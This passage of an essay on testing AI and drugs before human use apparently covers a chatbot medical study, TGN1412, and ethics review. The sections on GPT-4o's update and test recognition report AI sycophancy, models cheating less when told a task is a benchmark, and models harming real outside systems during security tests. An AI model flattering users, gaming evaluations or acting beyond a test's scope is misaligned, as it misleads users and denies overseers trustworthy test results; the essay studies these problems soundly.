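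All three models date from 2024 and are far behind the best ones available now. Bean's team accepts that its results are a lower bound and that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. It is less clear whether people would get more out of them. The old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only five percentage points. A newer model could help much more by asking how the headache began, or by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

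The age of the models is therefore a good reason not to apply the study's percentages to today's chatbots, but it is a much weaker defence of the tests. If a model with a near-perfect score can leave its users no better off than a search engine would, a slightly higher score on the same test can't show that the problem is solved. To show that, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with people.

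The participants also weren't ill. They received £2.25 each to read about somebody else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might try harder to describe it. Real patients can also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but they may be frightened or confused, and they don't have a written summary of what is wrong. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, so their experiment was partly synthetic, with real users and invented illnesses. It's hard to say which way this biased the results.

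The scoring for identifying conditions exaggerates the gap between the models alone and the participants. An answer counted as right if any condition on it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3% and participants about 43%, though Llama 3's lead over its own users could have been due to chance. The comparison between people with and without a model doesn't have this problem, since the same rule applied to everybody's answers.

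The evidence about simulated patients is also more limited than the evidence about people. The team added the tests without human participants after registering its study plan, and it used only one model and one set of instructions for the simulated patients. A better simulated patient may be possible, but its makers would need human results like these to show that it is better.

Even doctors seem to have trouble making good use of a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

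After the Oxford experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. They had been no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, so their approval was a poor measure of whether the model had helped them.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI relied on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and the update made the model sycophantic. Its replies flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release.

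| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions and tasks | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
| Live comparison with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide; none tracked sycophancy |

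OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the experts' unease, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The live comparison also used these ratings, among other measures, so if people reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the comparison.

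This failure came from measurements that could not detect the harm, not from unrealistic users, since the people in the live comparison were real. Someone can give a thumbs-up today to advice that ends a marriage next month, and neither the rating nor the usage figures will show it. The comparison was also an experiment on people, whether or not an ethics board had reviewed it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. At that scale, a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 reaches 5,000 people. A live comparison with 10,000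 users would have about a 90% chance of including nobody affected.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the live comparison looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, explain the known limitations of small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy test should catch sycophancy if it returns. The promise about blocking releases may matter more, because it lets a tester stop a release over a problem nobody has yet learned to measure.

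OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A safety claim that was reasonable for people asking about spreadsheets could therefore have become outdated without any change to the model.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, whereas a dose of propofol acts the same way in a trial as in an ordinary operation. The model's input often contains clues that it is being tested, such as an unlikely coincidence or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes how DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

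*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

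To see why this could spoil a test, let q be the share of test runs that a model treats as a test. The harm rate that the testers see is then

h_seen = q × h_test + (1 − q) × h_real

where h_test is the rate of harmful behaviour when the model treats the situation as a test and h_real is the rate when it treats it as real. Suppose h_real is 5%, h_test is zero and q is 96%. The testers see a rate of 0.2%, one twenty-fifth of the rate in real use, however many tests they run.

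A model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or accept it and behave the same anyway, so AISI's 96% does not measure q. Researchers also need to measure how recognising a test affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for leaving this out. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal activity, and it connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The criticism seems fair, since a safety claim needs both the direction and the size of the change.

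*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice warns that it is very tentative. Still, someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its rate of cheating almost fivefold.

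OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, with correct and wrong descriptions moving it in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

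Recognition can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers can't apply a standard correction. Hsu and Arnesen's method measures the gap for a particular model, but it needs decisions from real use, which aren't available for a new model until people use it.

Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether it has recognised a test, either. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both whether four models tended to distinguish tests from real use and whether they were able to. A model may be able to recognise a test without writing anything about it, and AISI's December results make that more plausible. GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill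 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, add that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they had expected.

### Tests that reached real systems

Synthetic tests can hurt people outside them, though researchers usually assume they can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

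It took months to discover all four cases. Anthropic disclosed three in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

AISI had a separate incident in July, after deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was acting against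 were simulated too. It also often took actions that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people.

In all five cases, a test meant to come before any contact with people affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. AISI paused its highest-risk security tests after its incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them.

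## What research ethics requires before a first human trial

The outsiders whose systems those models entered had never agreed to be part of an experiment. Agreement is one of the conditions that research ethics places on trying something new on people, but it doesn't make a study acceptable by itself. In broad terms, there are six conditions:

- The study has social value. Even a small risk is too much for a result that nobody needs.
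- The design is sound. A study that can't answer its question exposes people for nothing.
- The researchers have removed every risk they can without spoiling the study, and the remaining risk is reasonable for what people may gain or learn from it.
- Selection is fair. Researchers choose participants for scientific reasons, not because those people are poor or easy to recruit.
- Participants understand what will happen to them, agree freely and can leave.
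- People with no stake in the study review it before it starts.

Learning algorithms make informed consent unusually difficult because their policies change during the trial. A participant in the tenth week of Oralytics was getting messages from a policy that didn't exist when they signed up. The team could explain the learning rule to participants in advance, but couldn't tell them what policy it would produce.

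The condition about risk is usually the hardest to meet, because it depends on a prediction. Kimmelman and London (2011), in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, point out that official codes of research ethics call for careful, systematic judgements of risk and benefit but offer little guidance on what evidence to use. Researchers expose people to needless burdens when they expect too much of a treatment, and keep useful treatments from patients when they expect too little.

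### Equipoise and its limits

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment a patient gets, which seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to choose the best one. The usual answer is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. If the experts don't know, nobody is knowingly giving any patient the worse treatment.

Equipoise seems to describe late-stage trials quite well. Kimmelman and London cite several analyses of randomised cancer trials in which new treatments proved better than old ones about as often as worse. But only about 5% of the cancer products that enter human trials eventually get a licence, so an expert who knows that figure won't think a drug that nobody has taken before is as likely to succeed as to fail.

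There is even less uncertainty with healthy volunteers, since an untested drug can't improve their health and might damage it. Every expert would agree that they are medically better off not taking part. If research ethics required equipoise, no trial in healthy volunteers could go ahead.

Equipoise can also be too easy to satisfy. It requires uncertainty about which option is better on balance, but sets no limit on how bad the worst result could be. Experts might be evenly split on whether a new sedation controller would outperform an anaesthetist, while all agreeing that it could kill someone if it failed. Experts are also more likely to be uncertain about something that nobody has tested properly, so a developer could preserve equipoise by doing less testing.

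Kimmelman and London would justify early trials by the value of the knowledge gained and the removal of avoidable risks, without relying on benefit to the participants. They discuss plans to transplant fetal tissue into the brains of people recently diagnosed with Parkinson's disease. Earlier trials had used patients whom standard treatment no longer helped, but the new plans called for recent diagnoses because the tissue was supposed to protect brain cells that were still alive. These patients could manage their symptoms with ordinary drugs, so they had more to lose from brain surgery. Kimmelman and London recommend choosing patients who give up less by taking part, keeping their ordinary care up to standard, and telling them they are unlikely to benefit.

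Equipoise, or uncertainty about whether an intervention is better than the alternative, comes closer to justifying a first human trial when the algorithm is low-stakes. With toothbrushing messages, for example, nobody knew whether a message would make people brush longer, and the likely worst result was annoyance. Before testing an algorithm that doses a sedative, researchers also need evidence about how bad a failure could be.

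### TGN1412

Drug researchers also have to move from models to people, and the best-known case of that step going wrong is TGN1412, an antibody made by the German company TeGenero. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the immune system's T cells, and activated those cells without the other signal they normally need. TeGenero hoped it would multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

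Attarwala (2010) reviews the animal evidence in *TGN1412*. The antibody barely attached to rodent CD28, so TeGenero ran its main safety tests on two monkey species whose CD28 bound it about as well as human CD28 does. The monkeys received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks without becoming ill, though their levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another, rose moderately. TeGenero took 50 mg/kg as the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which researchers see no harm, and set the first human dose 500 times lower, at 0.1 mg/kg.

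The trial began on 13 March 2006 in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), staff infused one volunteer every ten minutes, starting at 8:00. By 9:10 all eight men had received an infusion, six of the drug and two of a placebo.

*Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody* reports that all six men who got the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their infusions, with headache, nausea and falling blood pressure. They were critically ill 12 to 16 hours after the infusion, and all went into intensive care. They survived, some with lasting effects.

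The regulator later confirmed that the drug was properly made and that the unit had followed the approved plan, so the plan itself was at fault. If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion before starting the second, five of the six volunteers would probably have been unharmed.

Two sets of reviewers had approved the trial, but nobody had planned it around a danger that everyone involved could have known about. The regulator's medical assessor called the balance of benefit and risk for healthy volunteers "favourable" and raised no questions about the gap between infusions. The ethics committee asked sensible questions about payment, infection screening and an overly technical information sheet. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion, and received a reply on TeGenero's own notepaper that the risk of a dangerous release of cytokines was low but could not be completely excluded.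 The committee still didn't ask why so many people would get the drug in one morning, or how staff would treat such a reaction.

### Why the safety margin failed

Some scientists first blamed a difference of up to 4% between human and monkey CD28, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work found the molecules identical. The likely explanation came in 2010. Human T cells called effector memory cells carry CD28 and release inflammatory cytokines when activated. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew in 2006 that the monkeys' version of these cells lacks CD28. The monkeys couldn't have the reaction at any dose, so a dose that was safe for them didn't show what dose would be safe for people.

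This is the same kind of error as training an exoskeleton in a simulator that doesn't model loose straps. The animal model left out the part that mattered, so testing more monkeys would have given the same reassuring result.

Dividing an animal dose by a large number can also do less than it seems to. In the simplest model of a drug attaching to its target,

share of targets occupied = C / (C + K)

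where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the targets. Suppose the safe dose in monkeys gives a concentration of 5,000K. It occupies 99.98% of the targets. A dose 500 times lower gives 10K, which still occupies 91%. To get down to 10%, researchers would have to cut the dose by another factor of 90.

The European Medicines Agency changed its guidance after the trial. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers convert doses between species, describes three changes for high-risk biological drugs. Researchers should base the first dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a person. They should also test the drug on human tissue outside the body and use sentinel dosing, in which one person gets the drug before the others.

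The human tissue test might have caught the danger of TGN1412, but only if researchers had done it the right way. The drug had passed TeGenero's laboratory tests on human white blood cells. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes new tests in which scientists fixed the antibody to a surface before adding the cells, which then released large amounts of cytokines. Researchers could have run such a test before the trial, but it became obvious only after the disaster.

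Sentinel dosing works even if nobody knows what will go wrong. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government expert group recommended it in 2006. The group added that patients may be better first subjects than healthy volunteers when a drug acts on the immune system. The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify the waiting time between people in every first trial. It also recommended keeping healthy volunteers out of high-risk trials, and using a hospital with full specialist care for any trial with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm.

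Dosing one volunteer first, as a sentinel, reliably reveals only harms that are common and quick. Within 90 minutes, the drug TGN1412 hurt everyone who received it. If it had hurt one person in five, the first volunteer would have had an 80% chance of being fine.

Fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, shows the problem with slow harms. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and 43 patients took it for two or four weeks without any obvious liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, in 1993, a patient's liver began to fail. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived only because of transplants. No waiting period of hours or days would have helped. A later study in woodchucks infected with hepatitis B found similar damage from the 12th week onwards, so a longer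 animal test could have revealed the damage before the trial. An adaptive algorithm may also need long tests, because its most harmful version might not appear until months into a trial.

### Judging the evidence and its track record

Kimmelman and London think reviewers should ask how good the studies done before a human trial were and how well similar treatments have fared.

Animal studies were often of poor quality. In one analysis that Kimmelman and London cite, only 12% of the studies assigned animals to groups at random, and only 14% had the results judged by someone who didn't know which animals had been treated. Unpublished failures made stroke treatments look about 30% more effective in animals than they were. AstraZeneca's stroke drug NXY-059 failed in people, possibly because the company developed it using rodents with normal blood pressure.

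Most of these checks also apply to algorithms. A reviewer can ask whether the team set aside its test cases before training, how many versions it tried before reporting the best one, and whether the simulated patients were as ill as the real ones. Reviewers would have learned a lot by asking these questions about much of the work on sepsis and insulin.

Lavery (2011) writes in *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* that judging human risk from animal data takes "a leap of faith", however good the data are.

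Looking at similar treatments can make that leap smaller. Kimmelman and London use "evidential conservatism" to mean considering only studies of the drug under review. Their main example is semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug designed to reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In a large trial, patients who took it developed dementia sooner and had more skin cancer. Eight other drugs meant to act on amyloid had already failed or proved too toxic.

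A simple rule from probability theory shows how much such a record can matter. If we know nothing else about a class of drugs, we can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. The estimated chance that the next drug works is then

(0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10%

Promising animal results shouldn't raise this estimate by much. Drugs rarely reach people without them, so most of the drugs that failed presumably had them too.

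Choosing the class is difficult. Kimmelman and London's eight drugs include atorvastatin, which doctors usually prescribe for cholesterol, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. It isn't obvious that the results for either help much in predicting those for semagacestat. Kimmelman and London allowed that some version of the approach might eventually work, and the FDA has since approved two antibodies against amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, that modestly slow the disease. A poor record is a reason to expect less from the next attempt, but it doesn't prove that the attempt will fail.

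A record of similar treatments can be even more useful for judging harm. Attarwala notes that three other antibodies had caused reactions like TGN1412's in small numbers of patients. A reviewer who looked beyond TeGenero's own data would have had good reason to ask for a longer gap between volunteers.

The same method leads to different conclusions about different learning algorithms. Insulin controllers developed with the UVA/Padova simulator have a good record in people, while algorithms that recommend sepsis treatments do not yet have one. A reinforcement learning policy for insulin could belong with either group, because it uses the same simulator as those controllers but, like the sepsis algorithms, learned a strategy that no doctor or engineer designed. Reviewers should probably judge it by the less favourable record until its developers can explain why the better one applies.

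Kimmelman has also argued that first trials "should never exceed a modest translational distance" (quoted in *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing*). The idea is that if the trial differs too much from the tests before it, participants are in danger and a failure will be hard to interpret. "Modest" is vague, but reviewers can usefully ask how many things will be new on the first day. Testing a locked controller in a clinic, with patients like the simulated ones, introduces much less that is new than testing an adaptive controller in people's homes.

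### Should we judge algorithms like drugs?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. London (2019) used this history to defend learning algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow. Ratti and Zuchowski (2025) set out the argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Doctors often know only that taking a drug is associated with getting better, without a reliable theory or a view of the mechanism, so researchers test drugs in randomised trials. Learning algorithms also rely on associations, lack a theory and are opaque. The argument's conclusion is that we should test them carefully, as we do drugs, and not insist on an explanation.

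London's argument about explanations is convincing. Surgeons spent decades removing far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. TeGenero also had a detailed explanation of why its antibody would calm the immune system.

Ratti and Zuchowski reject the argument that randomised trials will work for algorithms because algorithms, like drugs, are opaque. Trials have proved effective for drugs despite their opacity, not because of it, so the opacity of algorithms doesn't imply that trials will work for them too.

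Ratti and Zuchowski would keep the comparison between algorithms and drugs as a source of research strategies. Their model is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the link between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating one code into another. The comparison with codes proved nothing about cells, but it gave biologists a method to try. Ratti and Zuchowski borrow Kimmelman's idea of an "intervention ensemble" from drug research, meaning the drug and everything people must know to use it well, such as the dose, the timing and the right patients. Their "learning ensemble" for algorithms covers the conditions in which a system works, how its makers measured its performance, and what it is for.

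The objection is correct, but it weakens London's position less than it might seem to. Randomisation works because chance makes two large groups similar before treatment, whatever treatment follows. Ratti and Zuchowski themselves describe a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their breast scans read by two people or by one person with an AI system. The groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI group needed much less work from radiologists. A trial like this can show whether a particular version of a system helped in a particular place, but it is harder to know what the result means for other places and later versions.

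Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that drug trial results apply to new settings more reliably than results for learning algorithms. If a drug trial included the relevant kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere. A learning algorithm may do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or labels differ. Grote cites a system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not use many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Results also depend on the clinicians who use the system.

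*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, offers a partial answer by applying the intervention ensemble to AI as well. A drug also fails if doctors give it to the wrong patients or at the wrong dose, so drugs and algorithms both need instructions that say where they work and where they stop working. The paper notes that two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to beat standard care. On this view, drugs and algorithms differ only in degree, but the degree matters. A pharmacist can read a patient's weight off a scale, while the Toronto team had to investigate to discover that its kidney model depended on the format of its image files.

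Another difference, which matters more for a first exposure, is that most algorithms have no dose scale. Researchers can start a drug at a level where they expect no effect and increase it slowly, but they can't give a patient a fraction of a diagnosis. Treating fewer patients limits how many people an error can reach, but doesn't make the error any smaller for each of them. Some algorithms have something like a dose, such as the maximum torque of an exoskeleton. Even with these, a lower setting isn't always safer, because a controller that gives too little insulin can seriously harm a person with diabetes.

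An algorithm can also change during the trial, as the Oralytics algorithm did every week by design. Every vial of TGN1412, by contrast, was supposed to contain the same molecule, and a chemist could check that it did. If TeGenero had altered the antibody halfway through, people would have considered it a new drug.

Algorithms are in some ways easier to test safely than drugs. A developer can run a program on the same case a thousand times, feed it emergencies that would be unethical to create, and run it alongside real doctors without showing them its output. Drug testing has no equivalent of that last step, because a patient has to take the drug. Staff can also switch off a controller in seconds. Algorithm developers therefore have less excuse than drug makers for skipping early tests.

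### What delay costs

Extra tests take time, and patients may die waiting for an algorithm that would have saved them. Opponents of excessive caution also point out that without the algorithm, patients rely on doctors, who make mistakes too. If an opaque system would miss fewer cancers than radiologists do, refusing to use it until someone can explain it harms the patients whose cancers only the system would have caught.

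The cost of delay depends on how likely the system is to work. Suppose a controller would treat 100,000 patients a year and, if it works, save 1 in every 1,000 of them. Then

expected deaths from a year's delay = chance that it works × 100,000 × 1/1,000

If a system would save 100 lives a year when it works, and it has a 50% chance of working, a year's delay leads to 50 more deaths on average, compared with 5 if the chance is 5%. People who argue for speed often assume that the system works before a trial has tested it.

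Even the lower figure is large compared with the danger to a few volunteers. If six people each face a 1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.06. Research ethics still limits what researchers may ask of one person for the sake of others, because the volunteers bear the risk while other people get the benefit. If only total expected deaths mattered, almost any rush to a first trial would look justified. Reasonable people disagree about where the limit should be. The Royal Statistical Society called for public debate on how much risk is acceptable for healthy volunteers.

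The most valuable precautions are often quick. Waiting a day between the first and second volunteers would have delayed TeGenero's trial by one day. In the example above, with a 5% chance of success, a day's delay means about 0.014 more expected deaths. The silent trial that caught the Toronto model's fault took about four months. But another year of simulation may do far more harm through delay than it prevents if the simulator leaves out important factors.

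Rushing one trial can also delay others. After the TGN1412 disaster, companies put six other first trials on hold before they started, while they waited for expert advice. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to drop slow tests that reveal little, but not to skip sentinel dosing or a few months of silent running.

### A decision procedure for opaque AI

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) try to turn this balance into a procedure for hospitals. Like London, they judge a system by its reliability, not by whether anyone can explain it.

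A hospital first asks whether the system has a reasonable scientific basis, which can come from outside medicine. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as old equipment or biased training data. Next it estimates the risks and benefits and puts the system into one of three categories. Finally it considers the cost and whether patients need to consent.

| Category | Examples | Ethics committee approval | Human oversight | Next evidence to collect |
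|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images | Not needed | Minimal | Monitoring during normal use |
| Moderate risk | Judging urgency in emergency departments, allocating livers for transplant | Needed | Required | A comparative study, such as a randomised trial |
| High risk | Selecting embryos for IVF | Needed | Required | Early studies of safety and usefulness |

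The procedure has several strengths. It compares a system with what human clinicians actually achieve, saves the most scrutiny for the most dangerous systems, and requires hospitals to review a system's category as the system or the evidence changes. The review requirement suits adaptive algorithms well.

The estimate of risk and benefit is its weakest part. Allen and colleagues calculate

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

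expected benefit = probability of benefit × size × uncertainty

where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, and confidence is a number from 0 to 1. Multiplying risk by uncertainty makes sense, because it pushes poorly understood systems into a more cautious category. But multiplying benefit by uncertainty means that weaker evidence makes a system look *better*.

Suppose a system scores 1 for risk and 2 for benefit before the adjustment, which divides each score by the hospital's confidence in it. With full confidence, the scores stay the same. If confidence in both falls to 0.1, they become 10 and 20, so the system's advantage grows from 1 point to 10 because the hospital knows less. If only the evidence of benefit is weak, the scores are 1 and 20. A cautious formula would multiply the benefit by confidence instead. With confidence in both at 0.1, the scores would be 10 for risk and 0.2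 for benefit, and the hospital would wait for more evidence.

Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the risk categories, to allow for different circumstances. Two hospitals could therefore put the same system in different categories, and a hospital that wants to use a system can choose whichever category is convenient. Allen and colleagues class liver allocation as moderate risk, even though they say a wrong decision could be a matter of life or death. Moderate-risk systems may skip the early safety studies and go straight to a comparative trial. In drug research, that would mean giving a new compound to hundreds of people without first trying it on a few.

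The procedure also lets a hospital consider going ahead when experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This has the same weakness as equipoise, because a divided panel may still agree that the worst result would be terrible. A safer rule would let disagreement justify a small, closely watched study and require more agreement before wider use.

The Toronto kidney model would probably have counted as minimal risk, since it analysed diagnostic images and had done well on old records. Allen and colleagues say the technical assessment may include a silent trial but don't require one. A hospital could have followed all their steps, introduced the model without asking an ethics committee, and discovered only when using it on patients that the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

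## How ethics boards review studies of learning algorithms

In the United States, two sets of federal rules determine whether an ethics board must review a study. The Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies carry out, pay for or regulate. The FDA's own rules cover tests of medical devices, regardless of who pays for them. A study can fall under both. The FDA proposed changes in 2022 to bring the two closer together but never finalized them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

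### When US law requires a review

The Common Rule applies only to research that involves human subjects. *Protection of Human Subjects*, the rule's text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom researchers intervene or interact with to get information about them, or whose identifiable private information they use. Intervening includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, so sending people prompts to brush their teeth counts as an intervention.

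Some research on people is exempt. For learning algorithms, the most important exemption is for existing data. It applies if the data are public, if researchers record them in a way that hides who the people are, or if they are health data whose use federal privacy law already governs. Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as an online game. These must be brief and harmless, and the participants must be adults who agree in advance. A study that sends people prompts for ten weeks would probably not count as brief.

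For studies that aren't exempt, the review depends largely on whether the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. One experienced board member can approve many minimal-risk studies alone, in a process called expedited review. The full board reviews riskier studies at a meeting. A board can also waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare and the research couldn't practicably be done without it.

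Software that diagnoses or treats people can be a medical device. UCSF's *Significant vs. Non-Significant Risk Devices* explains that a device study needs either an investigational device exemption (IDE) from the FDA or an ethics board's finding that the device does not pose a significant risk. Significant-risk devices include those that could seriously harm a participant and either support life or matter greatly to diagnosis or treatment. Under the eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, a study of other devices can usually start without an application to the FDA if the sponsor gets the board's approval and meets requirements such as consent, monitoring and record-keeping.

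The board's finding about risk can determine whether the FDA examines a device before researchers try it on people. A controller that doses propofol by itself would clearly pose a significant risk. A program that recommends a dose to a doctor is harder to judge, because the risk depends on how often the doctor would catch a bad recommendation.

### How data work turns into a trial

Suppose a hospital team builds an algorithm to recommend vasopressor doses for sepsis. The project might go through these steps:

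| Step | Effect on patients | Likely review in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Train on records without names or other identifiers | None on their care | Outside the Common Rule |
| Train on identifiable hospital records | None on their care | Often exempt |
| Run silently on current patients | None on their care | Often expedited, possibly without consent |
| Show the recommendations to the doctors treating them | Doses may change | Usually the full board, and the FDA if the risk is significant |

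In a study of a learning algorithm, changing one display setting may be what first exposes patients to it, which is easier to miss than the first dose in a drug trial. The software, staff and data feed can all stay the same, so a team that has worked under an exemption for two years may not notice that it now needs a different kind of approval.

A hospital can also reach the last step without a board's review if it installs the algorithm to improve its own care. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) explains that local quality improvement doesn't usually count as research, but may if the hospital plans to apply the lessons elsewhere. A hospital-wide installation might not need the board approval that the Common Rule would require for a small trial, even though patients would face the same doses and far more of them would be exposed.

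Switzerland decides which studies need an ethics committee's approval by their subject matter. Its Human Research Act, in force since 2014, covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body, whoever funds it. A company testing a sepsis algorithm on Swiss patients would therefore need approval. Research on how to change people's political opinions falls outside the Act, so a university's own committee may be the only one to review it.

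### The advice of SACHRP

In October 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US Department of Health and Human Services, approved *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*. The document argued that AI researchers were relying on exemptions written before such work was common, so much of their research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". For example, removing names from records protects people less than it used to, because researchers can identify them by combining datasets.

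SACHRP also considered the claim that testing an algorithm on data isn't research because it produces a tool rather than general knowledge. The committee accepted this only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original dataset. Developers who want to use an algorithm on other people are doing the same thing as the makers of a new diagnostic test, and SACHRP wanted the same oversight for both. This is a good argument because an algorithm trained on one group of patients is useful only if its results hold for others.

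One criticism of ethics review is that boards count a study's long-range benefits but not its long-range harms. Under the Common Rule, a board considers the value of the knowledge a study may produce, which mostly benefits people outside the study. But it should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. Suppose a sepsis algorithm works well on average but badly for patients with kidney disease. The board can count the future patients the algorithm would help, but not the future kidney patients it would harm. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections asked the Department of Health and Human Services for guidance on harms to groups.

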